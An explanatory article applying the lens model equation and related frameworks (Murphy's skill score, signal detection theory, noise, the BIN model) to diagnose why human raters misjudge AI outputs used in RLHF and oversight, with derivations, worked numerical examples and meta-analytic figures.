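# Why human raters misjudge AI outputs: knowledge, consistency and task predictability

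## Raters, cues and criteria

A human rater scores or compares the outputs of an AI system, such as answers to questions, translations or pieces of code. Developers use these ratings to train, test and monitor their models. The ratings are often wrong. A rater may prefer a false answer to a true one, or reject sound code, and reducing such mistakes requires knowing what causes them. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in doctors, weather forecasters and personnel officers, who also have to infer something they cannot see from things they can. The framework psychologists use is the lens model, and an equation based on it splits a person's accuracy into parts that have different causes.

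### What raters do

The simplest task is to score one output on its own. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a typical five-point scale, on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Such a scale combines correctness and clarity in one number, so a rater who sees a clear but wrong answer has to decide for themselves how much each should count.

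Comparison is more common in training. The rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, often also marking how much better it is. Some scales have five points, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while others have eight points and no tie. Comparison suits people because they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Consumer products collect cruder feedback, a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply.

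Raters can also mark errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes two standard protocols for this in machine translation. In MQM, annotators highlight each faulty stretch of text and give it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. In ESA, they highlight the faults without categorizing them, then use the marks as a guide to an overall score from 0 to 100. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) extends ESA to several translations of one text on the same screen and ties the scores to written descriptions. For example, 45–60% means that a translation is usable only after substantial revision. In mathematics, raters may label every step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect.

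### Where the ratings go

Ratings became central to AI through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Developers first train a language model, a system that writes text, to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives an answer to a request a single number as its score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

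The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This procedure does not check whether the chosen answer was true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not true, and that the rater may simply have found it better than the alternative on the screen. He adds that biases common among raters pass easily into the finished model.

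AI models now supply much of this feedback at lower cost, but people still contribute. According to Lambert, leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people must still establish the right answers for tests of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers.

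People also use ratings to evaluate finished models. On LMArena, a public website since renamed Arena, visitors read answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one, and the votes feed a public leaderboard. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes. People also act as raters in oversight, when they decide whether to accept a particular piece of AI work. For example, one of Anthropic's products scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a human to review. If the reviewer makes a mistake, it may go straight into working software.

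### Judging what is not on the page

Suppose a rater reads AI answers to technical questions and scores each one from 1 to 10 for how likely it is to be correct. The questions include how to restore a damaged database and which setting controls a timeout. The rater has to score each answer before anyone knows whether it is correct. Engineers later test every answer and record the result.

The criterion is the true state that the rater is trying to judge, here whether the answer is correct. The rater cannot observe the criterion, but she can observe cues, which are properties of the output from which a person might infer it, such as its length, a confident tone, a quotation from the manual or a test that the code passes. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues compare the cues to a lens through which a person views an object, and stress that cues are typically fallible.

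Cue validity is the strength of the relation between a cue and the criterion. Suppose a rater sees 200 answers, of which 120 are correct. Of the 100 answers that come with a passing test, 80 are correct, compared with 40 of the 100 without one. The correlation between a passing test and correctness is about 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Suppose also that 100 of the answers have a confident tone and 100 a hesitant one. If 60 answers in each group are correct, tone has a validity of zero.

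Cue use is how strongly a cue is related to the rater's judgments. If her scores correlate 0.5 with tone and only 0.1 with the passing test, she is relying on the wrong cue. In the lens model, the cues sit between the criterion and the judgments, and researchers use the same statistics to relate the cues to each. Accuracy, which psychologists call achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion across all the answers. Cues are often correlated with each other, which makes cue use harder to interpret. If long answers more often include a test, a rater who cares only about tests will appear to reward length as well.

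### Three ways to be wrong

A rater who trusts tone too much lacks knowledge, which here means knowing how much weight each cue deserves. For example, she gives a 9 to an answer that is worded without hedging but names the wrong setting, and a 4 to a hesitant answer with a passing test. The evidence she needed was on the page, but she gave it too little weight.

Suppose instead that she has learned to ignore tone and look for tests. On Monday she gives an answer an 8. On Thursday, when she is tired or has just read several much better answers, she gives the same answer a 5. Neither the answer nor her understanding of the cues has changed, so at least one of the scores is off because she applied that understanding inconsistently.

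A rater who gives each cue the right weight and applies those weights consistently can still misjudge an answer. For example, a question might ask for the default timeout in one version of a software library, and the whole answer might be "thirty seconds". The answer includes no test or quotation, and a false answer would look the same. The rater can only go by how often short answers of this kind turn out to be right. In the lens model, this is called low task predictability, which means that the visible evidence does not settle the question for any rater.

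### From Heider's lens to Hammond's clinicians

The lens analogy comes from the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider. In a 1926 essay, he considered how people perceive distant things when only a medium, such as light, reaches them. He wrote that a lens collects the scattered rays from one point and brings them back together. Egon Brunswik, a younger colleague in Vienna, sketched a lens model in 1934 and gave it its full form in 1952. Wolf (2003), in *Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik*, argues that Heider used the analogy first, and Brunswik himself credited two of Heider's papers with laying the groundwork for it.

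Brunswik added measurement and insisted that psychologists study the environment as closely as the person in it. He held that because no single cue is fully dependable, people learn to rely on several and substitute one for another. He also placed the sources of error on both sides of the lens. Some errors arise because the perceiver is imperfect. More fundamentally, he wrote in 1956, they arise from the "intrinsic undependability" of the links between objects and cues, which is the problem facing the rater with the thirty-second timeout.

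Wolf reports that Heider, in his notebooks, called Brunswik's version of his idea a "distorted lens analogy" and complained that it treated cues as separate signals to be added in a simple statistical sum. The complaint has some force, because later researchers usually model both the criterion and the judgment as weighted sums of the cues. Kenneth Hammond, the student of Brunswik who did most to establish this practice, admitted in 1996 that he had overemphasised the technique and that nothing in the lens model requires it (quoted in Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*).

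In a 1955 paper, Hammond was the first to apply the model outside perception. His student Todd had asked 10 clinicians to judge the intelligence of 78 patients from the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in a series of inkblots. The cues were four scored factors of the test, and the criterion was the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. Hammond measured each clinician's accuracy as the correlation between their 78 judgments and the patients' IQ scores. The median accuracy was 0.47.

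That low figure seems mostly to reflect how weakly the four factors predict intelligence, rather than middling skill among the clinicians. Hammond also fitted a weighted sum of the same factors to the IQ scores, using the weights that predicted IQ best, and it reached a correlation of only 0.479, about the same as the typical clinician. The comparison is somewhat rough, because it sets the median of ten people against one formula, and a clinician could have noticed something that a weighted sum misses. But Hammond also found that the clinicians' median accuracy rose to 0.64 when they had the verbal record of the patients' responses as well, which supports the same explanation.

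The ten clinicians differed in ways the median does not show. Some relied on factors that did not predict IQ, while others neglected predictive ones. Hammond could see this because he had also fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's judgments. To check that these models described more than chance patterns, he built each one on 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85, so a very simple formula reproduced most of what a clinician did with the evidence.

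Hammond's paper also drew on a study by another student, Herring, who asked clinicians to judge from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. The study had no objective outcome to compare with the judgments, so Hammond could examine only how far a medical and a psychological clinician agreed. Dhami and Mumpower note that designs without such a criterion have since become the most common kind of lens model research. Arena has likewise collected millions of votes with no record of which answer was true.

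### Different failures, different repairs

In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues introduced the lens model equation, which expresses accuracy in terms of knowledge, consistency and task predictability, plus a term for whatever weighted sums of the cues leave out. They first applied it to data from Grebstein, who had asked clinicians at three levels of sophistication to predict the IQ scores of 30 patients from ten Rorschach cues. The equation showed that the three groups were equally consistent, but that the more sophisticated clinicians weighted the cues more closely to the way that best predicted IQ. Grebstein's own analysis had missed this difference, and he had concluded that performance did not improve with experience.

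Many other researchers took up the method. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered 78 papers that reported the equation's components, covering 259 task settings. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the lens model to language models and compares the weights they give to cues with the weights organisations give.

Kaufmann and colleagues call the equation a diagnostic tool. A developer who knows only that a rater's accuracy is 0.47 cannot tell which remedy to pay for, and one remedy cannot replace another. Telling the rater of technical answers that tone is unrelated to correctness may stop her from trusting tone, but it won't stop her scores from drifting between Monday and Thursday. Averaging several of her scores for the same answer would reduce the drift, but if she favors confident answers every time, the average will still be biased toward them. Neither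 remedy helps her judge the thirty-second timeout. For that she needs new evidence, such as the manual or a test result, much as the verbal records gave Hammond's clinicians more information.

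## The lens model equation, with a worked example

To find out which remedy a rater needs, an analyst has to collect three things for a set of outputs: the rater's judgment of each one, the criterion for each one, and a record of the cues that each one shows. The analyst then fits two regressions. A regression finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to some quantity, meaning that the squared misses add up to as little as possible. The first regression predicts the criterion, and the second predicts the rater's judgments from the same cues:

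Y_e = b_e1·X_1 + … + b_ek·X_k + u_e

Y_s = b_s1·X_1 + … + b_sk·X_k + u_s

Y_e is the criterion (e for environment), Y_s is the judgment (s for subject), and X_1 to X_k are the cues. The weights in the first line describe how the cues relate to the truth, and those in the second describe how the rater uses them. The residuals, u_e and u_s, are the parts of the criterion and the judgment that the weighted sums don't account for. For example, u_e is positive when an answer is better than its tests and tone would suggest, and u_s is positive when the rater scores it higher than her usual weighting implies.

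### Deriving the equation

The psychometrician Ledyard Tucker developed the version of the equation that became standard. According to Kaufmann's dissertation on lens model research, *Flesh on the bones* (2009), Tucker simplified the 1964 formula of Hammond and his colleagues by adding the term G.

The derivation starts by rescaling the criterion and the judgments so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This changes no correlation, although it does discard any tendency of the rater to score everything too high or too low. Accuracy, r_a, is then the average over all outputs of the criterion multiplied by the judgment. Writing Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s for the two weighted sums of cues, we have

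r_a = mean[(Ŷ_e + u_e)·(Ŷ_s + u_s)]

Multiplying out gives four terms:

r_a = mean(Ŷ_e·Ŷ_s) + mean(Ŷ_e·u_s) + mean(u_e·Ŷ_s) + mean(u_e·u_s)

The second and third terms, the cross terms, are both zero. If a residual were correlated with one of the cues, a different weight on that cue would have fit better, and the regression would have produced that weight instead. So each residual is uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with both predictions, which are weighted sums of the same cues. The argument fails if the analyst uses different cues in the two regressions or takes the weights from other data.

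The first term is the average product of the two predictions, which equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. The correlation is G. To get the standard deviations, note that the criterion has a variance of 1, and that the regression splits this into the variance of the prediction, R_e², and the variance of the residual, 1 − R_e². The prediction therefore has a standard deviation of R_e and the residual one of √(1 − R_e²). The same holds on the rater's side with R_s. Writing C for the correlation between the two residuals, the four terms reduce to

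r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The lens model equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly for any set of judgments to which the analyst has fitted both regressions, even if the rater does not think in weighted sums. The difficulty is in interpreting its terms.

### What each term measures

Task predictability, R_e, is the correlation between the criterion and its best linear prediction from the cues. It depends on the outputs and the analyst's list of cues, not on the rater.

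Consistency, R_s, is the corresponding correlation for the rater's judgments. The name is slightly misleading, because a rater can apply a rule identically every time and still have an R_s below 1. For example, she might never give more than a 3 to an answer without a test, whatever else it contains, and a weighted sum cannot reproduce that rule exactly. Karelaia and Hogarth label R_s "response linearity" in their diagram of the model, which is more exact.

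Knowledge, G, is the correlation between the two predictions. A G of 1 means that the rater's weighting orders the outputs as the best weighting would. But G does not prove that she uses the right cues. Suppose that only tests predict correctness, that a rater goes by tone alone, and that tests and tone correlate 0.6 across the answers. Her G will be 0.6, even though she ignores the tests. Karelaia and Hogarth credit Castellan's *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks* (1973) with pointing out mathematical constraints on how G can be interpreted. They found little sign of the problem in their own data, but suggest that this may be because so many of the experiments used uncorrelated cues. The cues in AI outputs are often correlated, so the problem is probably worse there.

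G can also be negative, which means the rater's weighting tends to put the outputs in the wrong order. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found this in some language models asked to judge whether each of 300 short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Laubrock computed the full equation from 34 properties of the text, such as word length and the share of adjectives. These cues predicted authorship moderately well, with an R_e of 0.56, or 0.40 on messages left out of the fit. But for the assistant-trained versions of four models, G lay between −0.49 and −0.61. Three of these four treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although both were more common in the human messages in this collection. Greater consistency would make such a judge less accurate, because it would apply the wrong weighting more consistently.

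### A worked example

Consider again the rater who scores technical answers, and suppose that engineers grade each answer by the share of their checks that it passes, instead of marking it right or wrong. The analyst records two cues, the amount of test evidence in the answer and the confidence of its tone. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. With invented numbers, the regressions give

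Ŷ_e = 0.80·tests + 0·tone

Ŷ_s = 0.42·tests + 0.56·tone

Tone has no bearing on quality, yet the rater gives it more weight than the tests. Because the cues are uncorrelated, each prediction's standard deviation is the square root of its summed squared weights. So R_e = 0.80 and R_s = √(0.42² + 0.56²) = 0.70. Knowledge is the average product of the predictions divided by both standard deviations: G = (0.80 × 0.42) / (0.80 × 0.70) = 0.60. If the residuals are uncorrelated, C = 0 and the second half of the equation drops out, which leaves

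r_a = 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.336

The table shows what happens when one component rises to 1 and the others stay as they are.

| Component raised to 1 | Accuracy (r_a) | Chance of ranking two answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.336 | 61% |
| Knowledge (G) | 0.56 | 69% |
| Consistency (R_s) | 0.48 | 66% |
| Task predictability (R_e) | 0.42 | 64% |

In the second row, the rater ignores tone and gives that weight to the tests, but her scores still vary as much as before. In the third, she still mistakenly prefers confident answers but applies that preference with perfect consistency. A statistical model of the rater, used in her place, would also have the accuracy shown in this row. In the last row, the answers now include evidence that determines how good they are, while the rater herself has not improved.

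The last column translates a correlation into a more familiar quantity. Draw two answers at random and ask how often the rater gives the higher score to the better one. If scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution, the probability is

P(correct ranking) = 1/2 + arcsin(r_a)/π

We can picture the rater's scores and the true quality as two directions separated by an angle whose cosine is r_a. A pair of answers differs in some random direction, and the rater misranks the pair when that direction falls between the lines perpendicular to these two, which happens with probability equal to the angle divided by π. When r_a is 0, the angle is 90 degrees and the rater ranks half the pairs correctly. The lens model equation still holds for a right-or-wrong criterion, but this conversion from correlation to error rate does not, because such a criterion is not normally distributed.

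Improving knowledge would raise accuracy the most in this example because knowledge is the weakest of the three factors. Since the factors are multiplied together, raising one from x to 1 multiplies accuracy by 1/x, which is 1.67 for knowledge, 1.43 for consistency and 1.25 for task predictability. Smaller improvements follow the same order, with an increase of 0.10 in knowledge adding 0.056 to accuracy, compared with 0.048 for consistency and 0.042 for task predictability. The equation leaves out costs, however, so a developer might still do better to improve a stronger factor if that is much cheaper.

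Making both knowledge and consistency perfect also adds more to accuracy than the sum of their separate gains. Perfect knowledge alone adds 0.224 and perfect consistency alone adds 0.144, but together they add 0.464. This raises the rater's accuracy to 0.80, at which she ranks about 80% of pairs correctly. That is the most she can reach while C is zero, because her accuracy then can't exceed R_e.

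### Residual agreement

The example set C to zero, but a real rater may notice things that the analyst did not record. Suppose that some answers recommend a setting that the software's developers have since withdrawn. The rater recognises its name and marks those answers down, and they do in fact fail more of the engineers' checks. The analyst has recorded only tests and tone, so this knowledge appears in neither prediction. It appears in the residuals, which now tend to be negative for the same answers. If C is 0.30, the second half of the equation contributes

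0.30 × √(1 − 0.80²) × √(1 − 0.70²) = 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.714 ≈ 0.13

Accuracy rises from 0.336 to about 0.46, almost as much as it would with perfect consistency. If the analyst then adds the withdrawn setting to the list of cues, the rater's accuracy stays the same, but the setting's contribution moves from C into the other three terms. The size of each component therefore depends on which cues the analyst records, and a low R_e may be due to a poor list of cues rather than a hard task.

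Kaufmann calls C nonlinear knowledge, while Laubrock prefers "unmodeled agreement". The second name is safer because several things can make C positive. One is an unrecorded cue, as in the example. Another is a valid use of the recorded cues that a weighted sum cannot express, such as trusting a confident tone only when the answer also quotes the manual.

A third possibility is that C reflects shared mistakes rather than skill, since people who supply the criterion may make the same errors as the rater. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, include a study in which 13 physicians judged the severity of heart failure from patient profiles, and the criterion was another physician's judgment. Physicians with similar training could make the same mistakes, which would raise C. The same risk arises when developers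 check crowd workers' ratings against an expert's ratings instead of a test.

Even so, the residual can contain useful information as well as noise. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which an outcome is the sum of two features and some noise. An algorithm has access to only the first feature. An expert sees both but registers only whether each is above or below zero, and the expert's predictions include some noise of their own. For some natural distributions of the features, the algorithm is considerably more accurate than the expert. But only the expert has any information about the second feature, so combining their predictions could be more accurate than using either alone.

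Alur and colleagues also devised a test for such information. They pair cases that are nearly identical on every recorded feature, randomly swap the expert's two predictions within pairs, and check whether the errors grow. If the expert knows nothing beyond the recorded features, swapping should make little difference. This test is stricter than looking for a positive C, because skilled nonlinear use of the recorded features can also make C positive but would not pass the test.

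They applied the test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score built on nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but the test gave strong evidence that the physicians' decisions contained information the score lacked.

Such information has value only if it sometimes changes what one does, as Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) point out in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. They combined a chest X-ray classifier with the readings of five radiologists on five conditions, which gave 25 pairs of reader and condition. On average across the pairs, the readings improved the predictions substantially. When the best action switched at a probability of one half, the readings could also change the decision in all 25 pairs. When false alarms were so harmful that one should act only above a probability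 of five sixths, the estimated value of consulting the radiologist was zero in 18 of the 25. Likewise, a reviewer of AI-written code might know something about a patch that an automated check has missed, but not enough to overturn a decision to reject it.

### Typical values

Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis indicates the usual size of each component. The figures below are means from the 2007 version, which draws on almost 320,000 judgments, with an average of 19 people per setting. The published 2008 version covers slightly fewer settings (249, from 86 papers).

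| Settings | Number | r_a | G | R_s | R_e | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Two cues | 69 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Three cues | 90 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| More than three cues | 97 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| With practice over many trials | 186 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Without such practice | 67 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

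An accuracy of 0.55 corresponds to ranking about 69% of pairs correctly, if the scores are normally distributed. Putting the overall means into the equation gives 0.53 rather than 0.55, because the product of averages can differ from the average of the products. Accuracy varied widely, from −0.06 to 1.00. Across settings, it correlated most strongly with knowledge (0.77), followed by consistency (0.52) and task predictability (0.40).

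Knowledge falls from 0.88 to 0.71 when there are more than three cues, while consistency and predictability hardly change. This matters for AI outputs, which offer far more than three cues. Some of the fall may come from other differences between field and laboratory settings, because all 48 field studies had more than three cues, compared with about a quarter of the laboratory studies.

The average for C may be too low. Many experimental papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered a zero for those, which they considered reasonable given how the experiments generated their data. The mean was 0.13 when people had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 when they received the cues as a list of values. It was also higher for experts than for novices. A person reading an AI's answer has to find the cues too, so an analyst should not assume that C is zero.

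A second meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* (Kaufmann and Athanasou, 2009), found lower accuracy. It combined 29 studies with 1,032 people and 43 tasks, and found a mean accuracy of 0.42. The mean was only 0.22 in psychology, but 0.58 in a mixed group of other professional fields.

The two results seem to differ mainly because they cover different kinds of study. Most of Karelaia and Hogarth's settings came from experiments in which people practised a task over many trials, often with feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose 2013 collection differs only slightly from the 2009 one, deliberately left such experiments out, reasoning that managers and physicians seldom learn whether their judgments were right. The mean accuracy they found was 0.39, or 0.45 after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. The last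 row of the table supports this explanation, since accuracy without practice was 0.44. According to Kaufmann, the figure in the published version was 0.41, almost the same as Kaufmann and Athanasou's.

These studies all concern older tasks, such as forecasting and diagnosis, and nobody seems to have applied the full equation to human raters of AI outputs yet. These raters often never find out which of the answers they scored were true, so the settings without practice are probably the closer comparison. Knowledge was the weakest factor in those settings, at 0.70, but task predictability was only slightly higher, at 0.72, so the averages alone give a developer little reason to improve one before the other.

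## Level errors and other ways to divide a rater's mistakes

The lens model equation explains a correlation, and a correlation doesn't reflect some mistakes that matter in practice. Suppose five answers deserve scores of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, and a lenient rater gives them 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10. She makes a level error, because every score is two points too high, but her scores rise and fall exactly with the true ones, so her accuracy (r_a) is 1. A cautious rater who gives 3.5, 4, 5, 6 and 6.5 makes a scale error, because he scores good answers too low and bad answers too high, but his accuracy is also 1.

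A level error does no harm when one rater compares two answers, because the extra points cancel out. But it can mislead a developer who accepts every answer that scores above 7, or who compares two models when a lenient rater scored one and a strict rater scored the other.

### Potential and actual skill

Weather forecasters had the same problem, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy proposed a remedy in 1988. Kirlik and Strauss (2003), in *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I*, explain how it works. Murphy starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between a judgment and the truth. He then compares the person with someone who knows only the true average and gives it every time:

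skill = 1 − MSE of the rater / MSE of always giving the average

A perfect rater has a skill of 1, and a rater with a skill of 0 does no better than always giving the average score. In the example, always answering 5 gives an MSE of 5.2. The lenient rater's MSE is 4, so her skill is 0.23. The cautious rater's MSE is 1.3, for a skill of 0.75.

Murphy showed that skill splits into three parts. If M and SD are the mean and standard deviation of the rater's scores (s) and of the criterion (e), then

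skill = r_a² − (r_a − SD_s/SD_e)² − ((M_s − M_e)/SD_e)²

The middle term is the conditional bias, which measures scale errors, and the last is the unconditional bias, which measures level errors. Unconditional bias lowers the lenient rater's skill score by 0.77, and conditional bias lowers the cautious rater's by 0.25. Murphy and Epstein conclude in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* that the squared correlation measures potential rather than actual skill. An analyst who knows the truth for enough answers can recover much of that potential by rescaling the rater's scores, without retraining the rater.

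The formula also implies that a rater with weak evidence should keep her scores close to the average, because conditional bias disappears only when the spread of the scores equals r_a times the true spread. If her scores have the right average but are spread as widely as the true values, her skill is 2r_a − 1. The rater in the earlier worked example, whose accuracy was 0.336, would then have a skill of −0.33. Her squared error would be larger than if she had given every answer the same score, even though she ranks 61% of pairs correctly.

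Both biases make sense only if the ratings and the criterion use the same units. For example, a rater's estimate of the share of checks an answer will pass can be 20 percentage points too high, but a helpfulness score of 7 can't be too high in the same sense unless the developer has defined what a 7 means.

### Seven components

In 1990 the psychologist Thomas Stewart put the lens model equation in place of the correlation in Murphy's formula. Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, then divided both sides of the lens again. They separated the true properties of a situation from the properties that an information system displays, and the displayed properties from what the person takes in. Task predictability becomes the product of environmental predictability and the fidelity of the information system, and consistency becomes the product of two reliabilities.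 If residual agreement (C) is zero,

r_a = predictability × fidelity × match × acquisition × processing

Match is another name for knowledge (G). The skill score is the square of this product minus Murphy's two biases, so it has seven components.

| Component | Example from rating AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Environmental predictability | Whether a patch fails depends on future traffic that nothing in the code reveals |
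| Fidelity of the information system | The rating page shows the AI's summary of a test run, which omits two failures |
| Match | The rater gives a confident tone more weight than a passing test |
| Reliability of acquiring information | She notices the test log in one answer and scrolls past it in the next |
| Reliability of processing information | She notices the same evidence on Monday and Thursday but scores it 8 and then 5 |
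| Conditional bias | She uses the whole scale although her evidence is weak |
| Unconditional bias | She scores everything two points too high |

The finer division matters when two causes need different fixes. The rater in the worked example had a consistency of 0.70, which could be the product of 0.875 for acquisition and 0.80 for processing, or the other way round. Highlighting the test log on the page would help with acquisition, but it wouldn't help a rater who sees the log every time and reacts to it differently each time. An analyst can estimate only the product from the scores. To separate the two, the analyst would also need a record of what the rater noticed, which could come from asking her to mark whether each answer includes a passing test before she scores it. Measuring fidelity requires comparing the rating page with the underlying logs.

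### Yes-or-no ratings

Many ratings are decisions, such as whether to approve a patch, rather than scores. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for tasks like spotting a radar echo, separates two sources of error in such decisions. It assumes that a reviewer forms an impression of each patch's quality and approves the patch if that impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the reviewer's impressions of sound and faulty patches are, and the response threshold is how good an impression must be for the reviewer to approve the patch.

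Suppose two reviewers each see 100 sound patches and 100 faulty ones. Ann approves 84 of the sound patches and 50 of the faulty ones, while Ben approves 50 and 16. If the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spreads, sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of sound patches approved) − z(share of faulty patches approved)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For Ann, z(0.84) − z(0.50) = 0.99 − 0, and for Ben, z(0.50) − z(0.16) = 0 + 0.99. They are equally good at telling sound patches from faulty ones, and each is right 67% of the time. Ann simply demands less. Training them to read code better would raise their sensitivity, but an instruction to be stricter or more lenient would be enough to change their thresholds.

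A lenient threshold is sometimes the right one. Ann's is better if faulty patches are rare and easy to undo, while Ben's stricter one is better if a single faulty patch could expose customers' data. Sensitivity combines everything that the lens model equation separates, so a low d′ could come from wrong weights, from inconsistency or from patches whose faults don't show.

The threshold also affects the correlation, whereas a constant shift in scores does not. Ann's and Ben's decisions both correlate 0.36 with the truth. A third reviewer with the same sensitivity who approved 98% of sound patches would approve about 86% of faulty ones, and her decisions would correlate only 0.23 with the truth. An analyst who put her decisions into the lens model equation could mistake her leniency for a lack of knowledge or consistency.

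Comparisons avoid this problem because a reviewer choosing the better of two patches, one sound and one faulty, needs no threshold for approval. The theory predicts that a reviewer with a d′ of 0.99 will choose correctly 76% of the time, although she could still favor whichever patch appears first.

### Noise between raters

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein start from disagreement instead of accuracy. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments and divide it into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others on average, and pattern noise arises because judges respond differently to particular cases. Pattern noise includes a stable part, each judge's lasting way of weighing cases, and occasion noise, the variation in one judge from day to day.

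For example, two raters score two answers. The first answer has a confident tone and no test, and the second has a hesitant tone and a passing test. Rater A gives them 8 and 6, and rater B gives them 4 and 6. Each answer averages 6, and the scores differ from that average by 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the total noise, which is the mean of the squared differences, is 2. Half of this is level noise, because A averages 7 and B averages 5. The other half is pattern noise, because A prefers the confident answer and B prefers the tested one. Only a second round of scoring could show whether these preferences are stable.

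The calculation doesn't use the true quality of the answers, so noise is easy to measure, but it can fall while accuracy gets worse. If B learned to score exactly as A does, the noise would disappear, and both raters would prefer the untested answer.

In a 2021 review in the Brunswik Society newsletter, Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth compared the book's terms with those of the lens model. They estimated occasion noise as 1 − R_s² and, in many situations, "objective ignorance", the book's term for what nobody could have known, as 1 − R_e². The estimate of occasion noise is probably too high for many raters, because even a perfectly steady rater can have an R_s below 1. The two sources of error also affect each other, since Kaufmann and colleagues note that how much people's judgments vary depends on how uncertain the task is.

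The reviewers found nothing in the book that corresponds to G. They also objected to the term "stable pattern noise", because such differences often reflect training, values and honest disagreement. One reviewer had worked with the US trucking safety regulator, whose investigators were imposing different fines for identical violations. His team fitted a model to each investigator's judgments and showed the group how their weights differed. After discussing the differences, the investigators agreed on a shared model for setting fines. That was a reasonable way to settle a policy question, but raters judging whether an answer is correct could agree on the wrong weights.

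Two raters who use the same weights can still disagree if they apply them inconsistently. The lens model equation also applies to two raters, with the second rater's judgments in place of the criterion. Without the residual term, their agreement is roughly G × R_s1 × R_s2, where G now compares their weightings. Two raters with identical weights and a consistency of 0.70 each would correlate at only 0.49.

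### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, propose another division, the BIN model, for people who state the probability of an event. In their introductory example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster estimates the chance of two heads. Without evidence she should say 25%. If she sees the first toss, she should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts then vary with the outcome, and this variation is information. If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, her forecasts are too high on average, which is bias. If she mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, her forecasts vary just as much, but this variation is noise because it has no relation to the outcome.

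To make this precise, the model adds up every signal for or against the event, past and future, into a single quantity Z*, which has a variance of 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. If Z is the forecaster's reading of the signals, then

bias = mean(Z) − mean(Z*)

information = cov(Z, Z*)

noise = var(Z) − cov(Z, Z*)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Information runs from 0 to 1, and noise has no upper limit. The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since they would otherwise correct for them.

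An analyst needs only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, not a list of cues. The model would therefore suit AI outputs, whose cues are hard to list, if raters stated how likely each answer was to be correct. But it estimates averages for groups of forecasters, so it can't be used to diagnose an individual. It also can't show whether a group has little information because the evidence was missing or because its members ignored it. The lens model equation separates these two causes into R_e and G.

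The same mistake can therefore have a different name in each scheme.

| Mistake | Lens model equation | Stewart and Lusk | *Noise* | BIN model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores everything too high | Not visible | Unconditional bias | Level noise, or bias if all raters do it | Bias if all raters do it, otherwise noise |
| Always trusts a confident tone | Knowledge | Match | Stable pattern noise, if raters differ | Noise |
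| Scores the same answer differently on another day | Consistency | Reliability of acquisition or processing | Occasion noise | Noise |
| Spreads scores too widely | Not visible | Conditional bias | Stable pattern noise, if raters differ | Noise |
| Cannot tell from the evidence | Task predictability | Predictability or fidelity | Objective ignorance | Low information |

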